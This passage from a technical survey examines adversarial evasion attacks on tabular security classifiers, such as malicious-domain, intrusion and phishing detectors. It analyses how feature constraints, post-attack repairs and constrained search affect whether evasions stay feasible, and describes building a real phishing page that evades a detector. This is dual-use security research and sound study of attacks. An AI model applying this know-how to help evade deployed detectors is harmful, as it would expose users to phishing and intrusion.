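| Penalty | Yes | 79% | 4 on average |

The first two attacks are practically tied, at about 404 and 405 of the 412 domains. These counts include infeasible examples. Chernikova and Oprea state that the Carlini-Wagner examples are not feasible, but they show only one and do not say how many they checked.

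They also do not say which features the attack was allowed to change, so "almost all" could mean nearly 89 or nearly 31. They describe the attack as unrestricted, which suggests 89. But in the printed example, the number of computers contacting the domain, which is not one of the 31 features, stays at 1. This is consistent with an attack limited to the 31 features, but also with an unrestricted attack, because 1 is presumably the lowest value in the data and the box constraint would stop the feature from falling further. If the attack could change all 89, part of the gap between "almost all" and four comes from the longer list of permitted features.

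### The published vector

The printed example shows six features of one domain. The last column gives the values that Chernikova and Oprea consider correct:

| Feature | Original | After the attack | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers contacting the domain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Connections | 15 | 233.56 | 233.56 |
| Average connections per computer | 15 | 59.94 | 233.56 |
| Average ratio of bytes received to bytes sent | 8.27 | 204.01 | 204.01 |
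| Maximum ratio | 8.27 | 240.02 | 204.01 |
| Minimum ratio | 8.27 | 119.12 | 204.01 |

When only one computer contacts a domain, the total number of connections equals the average per computer. The attack raised the total by 218.56 and the average by 44.94. The new values would fit a domain contacted by about 3.9 computers. The three ratios should also be equal, but the attack moved them to three different values.

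Whether a checker detects these errors depends on its rules. The three ratios still satisfy minimum ≤ average ≤ maximum, so a checker with only that rule would accept them.

The study's list of rules is also incomplete. It covers ranges, ratios, categories, sums and averages, but does not require counts to be whole numbers. The "correct" column therefore still includes a value of 233.56 connections, which no real domain could have.

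A feasible change can be large. One of the projected attack's examples raises the bytes received from 32.32 to 43,653.50 and the bytes sent from 2.0 to 2,702.62 (the fractional values suggest that the unit is larger than a byte). Both grow about 1,350-fold, so their ratio stays at 16.15, as the constraint requires.

### Why the unrestricted attack did worse at small distances

At small distances, Carlini-Wagner did slightly worse than Chernikova and Oprea's own attacks, although an exact search of the larger space would have done at least as well. At distance 20, the penalty attack's success rate was 19 percentage points lower than Carlini-Wagner's, so the ranking of these two attacks must reverse as the distance grows.

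The trade-off constant c may explain the result. For the penalty attack, they tried values of c from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the best for each model. They do not report how they set c for Carlini-Wagner. If they used one value for all 412 domains, it had to be large enough for the hardest ones, and on a nonlinear network it would have pushed the easier ones further than necessary. The attack would still fool the network on nearly every domain within distance 20, but would miss some of the closest examples. A positive κ or too few iterations could have the same effect.

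The range limits are another possible cause. If all 89 features ran from 0 to 1, no two records could be more than √89, or about 9.4, apart. A distance of 20 therefore implies a different scale, perhaps standard deviations. If the limits in the tanh substitution were not meant for the scale of the data, they could have excluded feasible examples that the constrained attacks could reach. The unrestricted attack could then do worse than the constrained ones even with a perfect search. In the printed vector, the number of connections rose from 15 to 233.56, so the limit on that feature, at least, was not very tight.

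The gap may also be too small to mean much. A difference of two percentage points, for example, would be only eight domains.

Restarting Carlini-Wagner from each example found by the constrained attack could separate these explanations. If the test kept either the starting example or the new result, whichever was closer to the original input, Carlini-Wagner would do at least as well as the constrained attack at every distance, provided its limits allowed the starting example. If they did not, the limits would be the cause.

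### Seven attacks on network connections

Grini and colleagues used NSL-KDD, an old but common benchmark of network connections labelled as normal or malicious. They rescaled the numeric features to run from 0 to 1, one-hot encoded the categories, and trained a network with three hidden layers. They then altered only malicious records, using seven attacks:

- Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which look for small changes
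- the fast gradient sign method, plus the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent, which repeat similar steps
- the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few influential features
- zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates gradients by querying the model

Grini and colleagues found that Carlini-Wagner had the lowest invalid rate of the seven attacks. They attribute this to the attack's small changes, which keep its examples close to valid records. They show its rate only as a bar in a chart. The highest rate for any attack was 80.3%.

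The meaning of "invalid" depends on their filter. For TCP connections, it works like this:

1. Convert the binary features and the protocol columns to whole numbers.
2. If the protocol is TCP, check that the UDP and ICMP columns are 0.
3. Check that every binary feature is 0 or 1.
4. Check that at least one service that runs over TCP is active.
5. Check that at least one TCP flag, a code for the state of the connection, is active.

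None of these steps compares one numeric feature with another. Grini and colleagues discuss numerical dependencies and mention durations, byte counts and packet counts, but their filter lets these take any value. A filter like this would accept the published domain vector, whose errors are all in totals, averages and ratios.

The categorical checks have gaps too. The text requires exactly one active category, but the printed algorithm requires only at least one TCP service, so a record with two would pass. The printed algorithm also never keeps a UDP or ICMP record. There may have been equivalent checks for those protocols, since the algorithm's inputs include lists of their services and flags. If not, every UDP and ICMP example counted as invalid, whatever the attack did to it. The filter also does not check whether the attacker could have changed the features in question.

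### Rounding and truncation

The filter's first step can decide the result. According to the text, it rounds binary features to the nearest whole number. The algorithm instead says "cast", which in most programming languages drops everything after the decimal point. The difference matters for a column that starts at 1:

| Value after the attack | Rounded to nearest | Cast to integer |
|---|---|---|
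| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Rounding to the nearest whole number erases every change smaller than 0.5. If the filter rounded all the one-hot columns this way, any attack with smaller steps would leave the categories intact, and every altered TCP record would pass.

The results suggest that the code did something other than round every column. Grini and colleagues generated no valid examples with the fast gradient sign method on a convolutional network. Rounding every column could not give that result unless the method's step was 0.5 or more, which would be unusually large. Casting to integers could, because it turns an active category's 1 into 0 if the attack lowers it even slightly. Leaving the service and flag columns unrounded could also give that result, since a value such as 0.97 does not equal 1.

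If the code did cast the columns, Carlini-Wagner's low invalid rate would depend on the implementation. The Torchattacks version should leave a column that starts at 1 unchanged, so it would pass. The reference code would return about 0.99999975, which casts to 0. Some implementations may also return the original record when the attack fails, and that record passes automatically. Grini and colleagues do not name the implementation they used.

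The attack's invalid rate may therefore be low either because the filter rounded away the attack's small changes to the categories or because the attack never changed them. In both cases, the rate gives no information about the numeric features, which the filter does not check.

Grini and colleagues also tested the examples on seven other models, before and after applying the filter. They report a "severity", which they do not define but which appears to be the percentage of malicious records that a model misses:

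| Model | Carlini-Wagner, before | Carlini-Wagner, after | Fast gradient sign, before | Fast gradient sign, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 35.84 | 25.55 | 36.09 | 1.61 |
| Decision tree | 32.83 | 23.29 | 32.56 | 2.26 |
| Random forest | 39.20 | 31.39 | 42.11 | 4.18 |
| Nearest neighbours | 35.29 | 25.75 | 35.77 | 0.76 |
| Convolutional network | 8.53 | 1.92 | 23.19 | 0.07 |
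| Convolutional network + LSTM | 10.14 | 0.53 | 24.05 | 0.05 |
| Convolutional network + bidirectional LSTM | 10.53 | 0.44 | 13.73 | 0.04 |

After filtering, Carlini-Wagner keeps 71–80% of its severity on the first four models but only 4–23% on the three neural networks. The fast gradient sign method keeps less than 10% on every model.

Some of the filtered scores are suspiciously alike. Carlini-Wagner and JSMA both score 25.55 on the support vector machine and 23.29 on the decision tree, although they change records in very different ways. The scores for DeepFool, projected gradient descent and the basic iterative method also match one another on each of the first four models. The records that survived filtering may have barely changed, in which case the scores mostly reflect malicious records that these models miss anyway. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Carlini-Wagner and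 JSMA differ on the other five models. Miss rates on the unaltered records would help settle this, but Grini and colleagues do not report them.

### Counting changed features on five datasets

He and colleagues counted how many features each attack changed on five standard datasets. The table gives the averages for logistic regression, counting each category as one feature:

| Dataset | Features | Numeric features | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent |
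|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 8 | 8.00 | 7.44 | 7.44 | 7.44 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 30 | 29.81 | 29.97 | 29.97 | 29.97 |
| Adult income | 12 | 4 | 3.71 | 3.95 | 3.68 | 3.68 |
| German credit | 20 | 5 | 5.01 | 4.65 | 4.31 | 4.31 |
| COMPAS (reoffending risk) | 11 | 4 | 3.80 | 3.94 | 3.93 | 3.93 |

Carlini-Wagner and the other three attacks changed almost every feature in the two numeric datasets. In the three mixed datasets, all four changed about as many features as there are numeric ones, and mostly left the categorical features unchanged.

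For the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, this follows from how the study appears to count categories. Both attacks could move each column by at most 0.3, so an active column could fall only from 1 to 0.7 and an inactive one could rise only from 0 to 0.3, leaving the original category with the highest value. He and colleagues probably converted the columns back into categories before counting, because otherwise dozens of one-hot columns would have counted as changed and the counts would not be so low. This conversion hides any changes the two attacks made to these columns.

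Carlini-Wagner has no such limit on individual columns, but its ten iterations per value of c were probably too few to move columns far from a starting value of 0 or 1.

The same explanation probably accounts for why Carlini-Wagner left immutable features unchanged. In 6,513 examples made from the income data on a neural network, DeepFool changed the person's race 648 times, sex 345 times and marital status 1,096 times, while Carlini-Wagner and the other two attacks never changed any of them. He and colleagues attribute this result to the one-hot encoding and warn against reading it as compliance, because nothing in these attacks protects immutable features.

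The study also checked relations between features, but only through individual cases. In one, DeepFool, not Carlini-Wagner, changed a person's age from 80 to 18 but left the age category at "greater than 45". The study gives no violation rate for any attack.

The number of changed features can also be misleading when an attack fails. Against a linear support vector classifier on the breast cancer data, Carlini-Wagner changed an average of 29.70 of the 30 features but moved the records an average distance of only 0.0018. Its success rate was 4.69%, while the model misclassifies 2.63% of records without any attack. On the income data, the success rate was 14.76% and the model's error rate without an attack was 14.65%. He and colleagues count an example as a success whenever its prediction differs from the true label, even if the model already got the original record wrong. They excluded Carlini-Wagner's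 results on this model from their comparison of the attacks' changes because its success rates were so low, but kept the other attacks' results on the model.

Failed attacks like these would score very well in a validity test because their records are nearly identical to the originals and would satisfy any rule with a small tolerance. A low invalid rate therefore means little without the feasible success rate.

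### Rules learned from data

In an earlier paper, *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) found that up to 82% of adversarial examples violated the constraints of their data, which is close to the 80.3%. This is not a Carlini-Wagner result either, because their experiments used projected gradient descent and their own attack, which changes one influential feature at a time.

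Sheatsley and colleagues learned the rules from training records instead of writing them by hand. Their algorithm starts with every rule it can express and removes any that a training record breaks. Suppose the records include SSH and DNS connections over TCP, and DNS and NTP over UDP. The remaining rules then reject SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP, because neither combination appears in the data.

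This method may reject a genuine record that combines values in a way the training data never did. To limit this, Sheatsley and colleagues focused on the most permissive set of rules the method can learn. The method can also miss violations because it sorts numeric values into bins before learning the rules. A feature can change within its bin without breaking any rule, so an exact relation such as total = count × average is enforced only approximately. Small perturbations benefit most from binning, as they do from rounding.

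The experiments used only 11 features from NSL-KDD and 10 from a phishing dataset. The 82% rate is the highest in these experiments and does not describe adversarial examples in general.

### Newer benchmarks

AURORA, the 2026 robustness tool from Silva and colleagues, includes Carlini-Wagner, but they left it out of their experiment and so report no validity figure for it. The tool checks one-hot categories but not totals or averages. Its constrained attacks round numeric features to whole numbers where appropriate and keep only the column with the highest value in each category.

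After this treatment, every example passes the one-hot check by construction, but some no longer fool the model. The effect was large for two other attacks. HopSkipJump changed the model's prediction for 81.8% of records without the treatment and 42.9% with it. For the Boundary Attack, the figure fell from 68.8% to 9.4%. Researchers who round their examples therefore have to run them through the model again before counting successes.

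Some benchmarks remove invalid examples instead of repairing them. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe one, TabularBench, which discards examples that change immutable features, have the wrong format or break relations between features.

### Comparing the studies

The table keeps the results for Carlini-Wagner separate from those for other attacks:

| Study | Data | Rules checked | Rounding before the check | Carlini-Wagner | Other attacks |
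|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernikova and Oprea | Web domains, 89 features | Totals, averages, ratios | None reported | Infeasible; one example printed, no rate | Two constrained attacks, feasible by design |
| Grini and colleagues | NSL-KDD | Binary values, protocol, service, flag | Binary and protocol columns, rounded or cast | Lowest invalid rate of seven attacks; no number in the text | Up to 80.3% invalid |
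| Sheatsley and colleagues | NSL-KDD and phishing, 10–11 features | Rules learned from training records | Numeric values sorted into bins | Not among the attacks compared | Up to 82% invalid |
| He and colleagues | Five general datasets | Immutable categories; other rules by example | Columns apparently converted back to categories | No immutable features changed | DeepFool changed marital status in up to 16.83% of examples |
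| Silva and colleagues | Network traffic, 4 features | One-hot categories | Only in constrained versions | Included in the tool but not run | No overall invalid rate |

These percentages are not comparable, because each study defines a violation differently. A single altered record shows how much this matters. Take a computer that opens three TCP connections and sends 1,200 bytes in total, with a minimum of 200, a maximum of 700 and an average of 400. Suppose an attack changes the count to 3.2, the total to 1,260, the average to 410 and the protocol columns from (1, 0, 0) to (0.9, 0.05, 0). The result depends on the check:

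| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every value is within its range | Valid | No feature leaves its range |
| Protocol columns are exactly 0 or 1 | Invalid | 0.9 and 0.05 are fractions |
| Protocol columns, rounded to nearest | Valid | They become (1, 0, 0) |
| Protocol columns, cast to integer | Invalid | They become (0, 0, 0), which is no protocol |
| Minimum ≤ average ≤ maximum | Valid | 200 ≤ 410 ≤ 700 |
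| Total = count × average | Invalid | 3.2 × 410 = 1,312, not 1,260 |
| Total = count × average, with the count rounded | Invalid | 3 × 410 = 1,230, not 1,260 |
| The same, with a tolerance of 5% | Valid | 1,230 is within 2.4% of 1,260 |

Rounding and tolerances favour attacks that make small changes, so they tend to improve Carlini-Wagner's measured validity relative to attacks that change every feature by a large amount. But they would not make every example valid. In the published domain vector, for example, the average number of connections is 74% below the value it should have.

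## Correcting the output after the attack

An analyst who already has a working Carlini-Wagner attack may prefer to keep it unchanged and adjust each output vector until it satisfies the feature constraints. This repair needs no new optimiser and can follow any attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues count 14 tabular studies that use some form of projection, which moves a vector that breaks the constraints to one that satisfies them.

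### Two examples out of 412

Chernikova and Oprea tried this on their malicious-domain classifier. They repaired the attack's output for the 412 test domains one family of interdependent features at a time. In each family, they kept the attack's value for one representative feature, such as the number of connections, and recalculated the features that depend on it.

With the repair, the attack produced 2 adversarial examples from 412 domains at distance 20. Without it, the attack had fooled the network on 98% of the domains. The paper gives the repaired rate as 0.005%, but 2/412 is about 0.49%, so the figure is probably the fraction 0.005 with a percent sign added.

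Chernikova and Oprea also found feasible evasions with two crude baselines, which appear to update dependent features in the same way as their own attacks. One chose which features to change at random and succeeded on 91.7% of the domains at the same distance. The other also drew the size of each change at random and still succeeded on 57%. Repairing the output of a strong attack therefore did far worse than changing features largely at random while keeping them consistent.

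The published vector illustrates how much a repair can change. Keeping its 233.56 connections means raising the average per computer from 59.94 to 233.56, a change almost four times as large as the one the attack made. The network misclassified the published vector, in which the two numbers were inconsistent, and the repaired vector is far from it.

A repaired example can fail because the network detects it again or because the repair pushes it beyond distance 20. Chernikova and Oprea do not separate the two. They also do not say whether the repair restored the 58 immutable features. If the attack changed those features and the repair reset them, the reset alone could have undone many of the evasions.

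### Why the repair restores detection

A detector with two features shows how a repair can undo an attack. Suppose its logit margin, with "benign" as the target class, is

score = 3a − 2b − 0.48

so a positive score means "malicious". In every real record a equals b, as the total and the average do when only one computer contacts a domain. The record starts at (1, 1) with a score of 0.52. Ignore range limits for now.

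The shortest step to the boundary is 0.52/13 = 0.04 times the weights with their signs reversed, or (−0.12, 0.08). The attack returns (0.88, 1.08), which has a score of 0 but breaks the rule. There are three obvious ways to make the features equal again:

| Repair | Repaired record | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a | (0.88, 0.88) | 0.40 |
| Average the two | (0.98, 0.98) | 0.50 |
| Keep b | (1.08, 1.08) | 0.60 |

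The detector catches all three, and keeping b leaves the record looking more malicious than it did at the start.

On real records, the score is a − 0.48, because the two features are equal and their weights add up to 1. The attack lowered the score by 0.52, of which 0.50 came from opening a gap between a and b and only 0.02 from lowering their average. Any repair has to close the gap, which also undoes the evasion.

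The nearest feasible evasion is (0.48, 0.48), which is 0.735 from the original record. The attack's output is 0.144 from that record, so it is a poor starting point for finding the feasible evasion.

### Buying slack with κ

With κ at zero, the attack aims for the decision boundary, so even a small repair in the wrong direction restores detection. Chernikova and Oprea print the attack's penalty in this form. A positive κ leaves some slack for the repair to use up. In the two-feature detector, it has these effects:

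| κ | Attack's output | Score if a is kept | Score after averaging | Score if b is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.88, 1.08) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1.73 | (0.48, 1.35) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 5 | (−0.27, 1.85) | −0.75 | 0.31 | 1.37 |
| 13 | (−2.12, 3.08) | −2.60 | 0 | 2.60 |

Averaging succeeds only once κ reaches 13. At that value it lands exactly on the nearest feasible evasion, but the attack must first move 3.75 away from the original record, 26 times as far as at κ = 0, and the repair then undoes most of that movement. Keeping a works once κ reaches 1.73, but keeping b never works, because the attack raises b, and raising both features together makes the record look more malicious. A rule that keeps one representative per family can therefore succeed or fail depending on the choice of representative.

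Averaging is the orthogonal projection for this rule, meaning that it moves the vector to the nearest point where the rule holds. For a linear margin and linear equalities, with no feature at the end of its range, the κ that such a projection needs follows from the two distances defined earlier:

κ ≥ starting margin × ((d_feasible / d_box)² − 1)

Here the ratio of the distances is √26, so κ must be at least 0.52 × 25 = 13. The detector for fractions that sum to 1 needs a κ of only 0.14 × 0.4 = 0.056, because its nearest feasible evasion is only 18% further away than the infeasible one. For the version of that detector whose feasible evasion is three times as far away as the infeasible one, κ must be at least eight times the starting margin, which is 0.14 × 8 = 1.12. If no feasible evasion exists, no κ is large enough.

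At κ = 0, the formula gives a blunt result: an orthogonal projection always restores detection unless the attack's output already obeyed the equalities.

Range limits can make even a large κ useless. Suppose a and b must both lie between 0 and 2. As κ rises, a falls to 0 while b reaches 1.67, giving an average of 0.83, which the detector still flags. Raising κ further increases only b, so the average starts rising again. With these limits, averaging fails for every κ, although (0.48, 0.48) is well inside the range.

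An attacker does not know the right κ in advance but could try several values, repair each result and keep the closest one that the network still misclassifies. Chernikova and Oprea do not report such a test. They conclude that adjusting the dependencies after an attack designed for continuous data is not enough. Their result supports this for the repair rule they used, but a better repair rule or an attack that leaves a larger margin might still work.

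### CaFA: a repair that often survives

CaFA, the attack system that Ben-Tov and colleagues built, also perturbs first and corrects afterwards, with much better results. It works in three stages.

Ben-Tov and colleagues first mined rules from the training data. Each rule, called a denial constraint, lists conditions that cannot all be true together. For example, a web page cannot have only empty links and also link to other sites. The mining algorithm allows a few exceptions, so one malformed record does not eliminate a useful rule. They then ranked the rules and used the best 5,000 for each dataset.

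The second stage, TabPGD, adapts projected gradient descent to tabular data. It scales each step to the feature's range, rounds whole-number features, and switches categorical features from one category to another instead of returning fractions. No numeric feature may move by more than 1/30 of its range. An optional extension adds the freezing procedure from Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack so that fewer features change.

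Finally, the solver Z3, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, repairs any example that breaks the mined rules. CaFA lets Z3 change at most half of the features, starting with those that appear in the fewest rules, and uses a binary search to change as few as possible. The repaired values must also be valid categories or whole numbers where the feature requires it, and must stay within the limit on the size of the changes.

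Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this on data about phishing pages, bank customers and adult incomes. The table shows their results on standard neural networks, before and after the solver's repair. Plain PGD is the ordinary image attack followed by the same solver.

| Data | Attack | Misclassified | Obeys the mined rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Plain PGD | 100% → 95.8% | 0.3% → 6.5% | 0.3% → 2.3% |
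| Phishing | TabPGD | 99.8% → 78.5% | 19.4% → 88.5% | 19.3% → 67.0% |
| Phishing | TabPGD, fewer features | 94.0% → 63.5% | 49.6% → 93.3% | 47.4% → 58.5% |
| Bank | Plain PGD | 100% → 30.9% | 4.9% → 48.5% | 4.9% → 14.1% |
| Bank | TabPGD | 77.1% → 54.5% | 10.2% → 56.7% | 9.9% → 28.4% |
| Bank | TabPGD, fewer features | 78.1% → 44.7% | 16.2% → 66.4% | 16.0% → 27.3% |
| Income | Plain PGD | 100% → 65.1% | 3.5% → 21.2% | 3.5% → 8.5% |
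| Income | TabPGD | 86.6% → 72.6% | 16.7% → 54.0% | 16.3% → 32.5% |
| Income | TabPGD, fewer features | 87.5% → 65.2% | 20.8% → 61.7% | 20.4% → 32.4% |

The repair also causes some of CaFA's examples to stop fooling the classifier. On the bank data, it lowered TabPGD's misclassification rate by 22.6 percentage points. But so many more examples satisfied the constraints afterwards that the feasible success rate roughly tripled on the phishing and bank data and doubled on the income data.

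CaFA also beat two attacks by Simonetto and colleagues that apply the constraints during the search. Their genetic search reached 43.5%, 8.8% and 20.5% on the three datasets, and their version of projected gradient descent reached 3.4%, 10.9% and 25.4%. Correcting the output after the attack is therefore not always worse than applying the constraints during the search.

### What CaFA does differently

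The same solver did little for plain PGD, so it alone does not explain these results. It helped little partly because it could not repair many of plain PGD's examples. On phishing data, only 6.5% of them obeyed the rules afterwards. Ben-Tov and colleagues let plain PGD change a feature by up to 100 units, so the solver may have had no valid vector within reach. TabPGD's examples were easier to repair. Among the examples that obeyed the rules after the repair, 50–76% of TabPGD's still fooled the network, compared with 29–40% of plain PGD's.

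A more likely reason than slack is that the repair has less to correct. Ranges, whole numbers and categories are already valid when the solver starts, and the solver changes as few of the attack's values as it can. Chernikova and Oprea's repair instead keeps one value in each family and recalculates those that depend on it. Slack is probably not the main reason, because TabPGD stops as soon as the network misclassifies the example. It may overshoot the boundary when it switches a category, but it isn't designed to.

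The rules also differ. To save computing time, Ben-Tov and colleagues mined only rules that compare a feature with the same feature in another record, which during an attack is a fixed training example. Such a rule can exclude certain combinations of values, such as a high value of one feature with a low value of another. It cannot express that a total equals a count times an average. These rules usually leave a record some slack, unlike an exact equality. CaFA's datasets also have only 10 to 13 features, against 89 in the domain classifier. Its results are therefore weak evidence that a solver could have corrected the domain classifier's 410 failures.

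Repair is even easier under looser rules. Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the experiment with rules mined by the method of Sheatsley and colleagues. On the bank data, these rules caught only 7.9% of deliberately broken records, compared with 75.1% for the denial constraints. On the phishing data, plain PGD with projection reached a feasible success rate of 67.1% under the looser rules, up from 2.3% under the denial constraints, and CaFA reached 87.6%.

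On the bank data, plain PGD had a feasible success rate of 54.3% without access to the rules but only 26.9% with projection. Projection should not have lowered the rate, because an example that already obeys the rules needs no repair. The two runs may have used different settings.

### Obeying mined rules and building a real page

On the bank data, CaFA's feasible success rate fell from about 78% with a poor set of rules to about 30% with a good one. Ben-Tov and colleagues rated each set by its F1 score, which combines soundness and completeness and was 13% for the poor set and 80% for the good one. Even a good set misses some impossible records, so the true success rate could be even lower. The set they chose for the bank data also rejected 11.7% of genuine test records.

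The researchers then tried to build real pages from the attacks' output, using 11 phishing sites from a public archive. For one site, CaFA's vector required a URL with one more character and one fewer digit, and code that uses the "mailto" function. They put that code in a part of the script that never runs. The altered page looked the same and evaded the detector. Across the 11 sites, the best variants succeeded about 55% of the time, which would be six sites.

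On the eleven sites tested, projecting onto the mined rules gave no improvement over changing as few features as possible, though eleven sites are too few to measure a small benefit. The mining had missed some of the finer relations between different kinds of links, so the solver could turn one impossible page into another. On phishing data, the same projection had raised the feasible success rate, as measured under the mined rules, from 47.4% to 58.5%, but that gain did not help anyone build a page.

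### Repairs after larger steps

Attacks that do not minimize the size of the change can lose less of their effectiveness when their output is repaired. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, attacked neural networks on four intrusion-detection datasets and then applied a rule-based repair. Their rules require that protocol columns are valid, that minimum ≤ mean ≤ maximum, and that TCP flags are zero for other protocols. At least one rule is an exact equation, which sets a feature's stored range to its maximum minus its minimum.

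With a maximum change of 0.1 per feature, the repair lowered the success rate of the fast gradient sign method from 63.7% to 51.5%, and that of projected gradient descent from 74.6% to 58.8%. About four-fifths of the successes remained in each case. The fast gradient sign method takes its full step even when a much smaller one would fool the network, so many of its examples should lie well past the decision boundary. Averaged over steps from 0.01 to 0.3, the repair lowered its success rate by only 6.2 percentage points, about half the drop at 0.1. This suggests that the drop was smaller at some of the larger steps, as one would expect if those steps moved examples further past the boundary.

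El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not run Carlini-Wagner. With κ = 0, Carlini-Wagner should do worse under the same repair, because it removes the margin past the decision boundary that a fixed step leaves.

### When a later correction can work

A repair preserves the evasion if it raises the logit margin by less than the available slack. When features must be whole numbers, an attacker can often ensure this with a slightly larger perturbation. Suppose all four features of the earlier detector are counts from 0 to 20, so that rounding moves each by at most 0.025 after rescaling. The detector's weights add up to 6.5, so rounding can raise the margin by at most 6.5 × 0.025 = 0.1625. Setting κ to 0.17 therefore preserves the evasion under any rounding and makes the perturbation only 6% longer.

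The repair step in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) rounds counts back toward their original values, so a count that the attack raised from 15 to 17.6 becomes 17 instead of 18. This keeps the feature within its limits, but it always undoes part of the change that fooled the network. It can also move a count by almost a whole unit, so it needs twice as much slack as rounding to the nearest integer.

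Restoring an equality removes most of the attack's effect when that effect came mainly from breaking it, as in the two-feature detector. A repair can also create a new mismatch that needs its own repair. Suppose a domain has result-code counts of 6, 2, 1 and 1, and the attack raises the first fraction from 0.6 to 0.7. Changing the first count to 7 to match also raises the total to 11, so the correct fraction is now 0.636. To avoid such loops, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* recalculates only features that an explicit formula defines in terms of others.

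Some researchers repair examples after the attack because this can guarantee that the output is valid. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data Using Generative Models* combines repair with a generative model, which can produce an example in one step once trained. The paper argues that including the constraints in the search may not ensure that every output satisfies them. A repair that always ends on a valid vector does ensure this, but only for the constraints it covers, and the repaired vector may no longer fool the network.

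Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud (2025), in *Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees*, describe an algorithm that guarantees valid, evasive examples. The algorithm, Tabular Constraint Guaranteed Evasion (TCGE), works with existing unconstrained attacks and applies the largest perturbation that the constraints allow. The paper reports that it was more effective than a specialised constrained attack. Under an equality constraint, shortening the original attack's step would not be enough. In the two-feature detector, every nonzero fraction of the step (−0.12, 0.08) makes a and b unequal, so the longest valid step in that direction is zero. An algorithm that handles equalities must also change the step's direction. Even then, it cannot guarantee evasion for every model, because some models have no feasible evasive examples.

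## Putting the constraints inside the search

If examples are repaired only after the search ends, the search can lower the logit margin by violating constraints, and the repair then undoes much of that reduction. Researchers have therefore changed the attack so that the constraints limit the search itself. The changes range from freezing single features to abandoning gradient descent.

### Masks and weights

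A mask multiplies each feature's change by 1 or 0, so frozen features keep their original values. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 33 account for which features an attacker can change, and a mask is the simplest way to do this.

A range limit can handle features that may rise but not fall. In the tanh substitution x′ = a + (b − a)(tanh(w) + 1)/2, setting the lower limit a to the feature's original value stops the feature from falling. The original value is then at the end of the range, where tanh is flat, so the search has to start slightly above it.

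Neither device handles relations between features, and a mask can break them. If the mask fixes the average but lets the total and the count change, almost any change to those two makes the average wrong.

This problem affects a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack made for network traffic. Teuffenbach, Piatkowska and Smith (2020), in *Subverting Network Intrusion Detection*, built the difficulty of changing each feature into the objective:

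‖w ⊙ δ‖₂ + c · g(x + mask ⊙ δ)

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and g is the misclassification term. The weights in w are 1 for independent features, 2 for features from which others are calculated, and 3 for features that are hard to change directly, such as the time between packets. At the minimum, each feature's change is proportional to the slope of g with respect to that feature, divided by the square of the feature's weight. If two features have the same slope, one with weight 3 therefore changes a ninth as much as one with weight 1.

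The weights lowered the attack's success rate only slightly. On records of denial-of-service traffic, the weighted version succeeded 50.8% of the time with c at 0.1, compared with 55.6% for the original attack. With c at 10, the rates were 87% and 87.7%. At the lower c, the weighted version left the most heavily weighted features almost unchanged.

The function g = log(2 − 2F), where F is the target class's probability, probably limited the attack at the lower c. In a two-class network, g equals Carlini and Wagner's early f₁ plus a constant, so it has the same weaknesses. Its slope is nearly zero when the network is confident, and it keeps decreasing without bound past the decision boundary.

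The weights increase the penalty for changing a total, but the attack doesn't recalculate the average when the total changes. Simonetto and colleagues describe the examples from this and similar attacks as "more restricted but not totally feasible".

### Computing dependent features from free ones

The tanh substitution works because the search changes w and the attack computes the feature from it. The same idea can enforce a relation between features. Suppose the search changes only the count n and the total s, and the attack computes the average as s/n before passing all three to the network. The average is then correct at every step.

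The gradient has to include the effect of the average. Write m_n, m_s and m_a for the margin's slopes in the count, total and average when each changes alone. By the chain rule, the slopes that the search should follow are

- for the total: m_s + m_a/n
- for the count: m_n − m_a · s/n²

If the margin's slope for the computer with 3 connections and 1,200 bytes is 0 in the count, 0.001 in the total and −0.006 in the average, an attack that treats the features as independent lowers the total. But changing the total also changes the average, so the true slope in the total is 0.001 − 0.006/3 = −0.001, and the attack should raise it. The true slope in the count is 0.006 × 1,200/9 = 0.8, even though the network gives the count no direct weight.

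Substitution also fixes the attack on the two-feature detector from the previous section, where the score is 3a − 2b − 0.48 and a must equal b. Replacing both features with a single variable t reduces the score to t − 0.48, and the Carlini-Wagner attack on t finds (0.48, 0.48), the nearest feasible evasion. The smallest c that works rises from 0.08 to 2.08, but the usual search over c would find it.

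For fractions that must sum to 1, the natural substitution is softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. The attack searches over one free variable wᵢ per fraction and computes the fractions as softmax(w).

With two fractions, this is the tanh substitution again, with (w₁ − w₂)/2 in place of w. The chain rule gives the margin's slope in wᵢ as

xᵢ · (gᵢ − (x₁g₁ + … + xₙgₙ))

where gᵢ is its slope in the fraction xᵢ. The formula subtracts a weighted average of the slopes, so adding the same number to every gᵢ changes nothing. This removes the oddity in the earlier fractions example, where adding 100 to every weight made the detector look 63 times easier to evade.

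For the fractions (0.20, 0.13, 0.33, 0.34) and weights (−3, −2, 1, 0), the weighted average is −0.53. The four slopes are −0.494, −0.191, 0.505 and 0.180, and they sum to zero. The distance term still measures changes in the fractions themselves, so the best feasible answer remains (0.228, 0.144, 0.302, 0.326).

Softmax has limitations too. A fraction that starts at 0 needs an infinite w, where the gradient is zero, so the search never changes it. Softmax also doesn't keep counts whole, which with ten connections would require each fraction to be a multiple of 0.1. It doesn't enforce one-hot categories either, because (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) sums to 1 but doesn't encode a single protocol.

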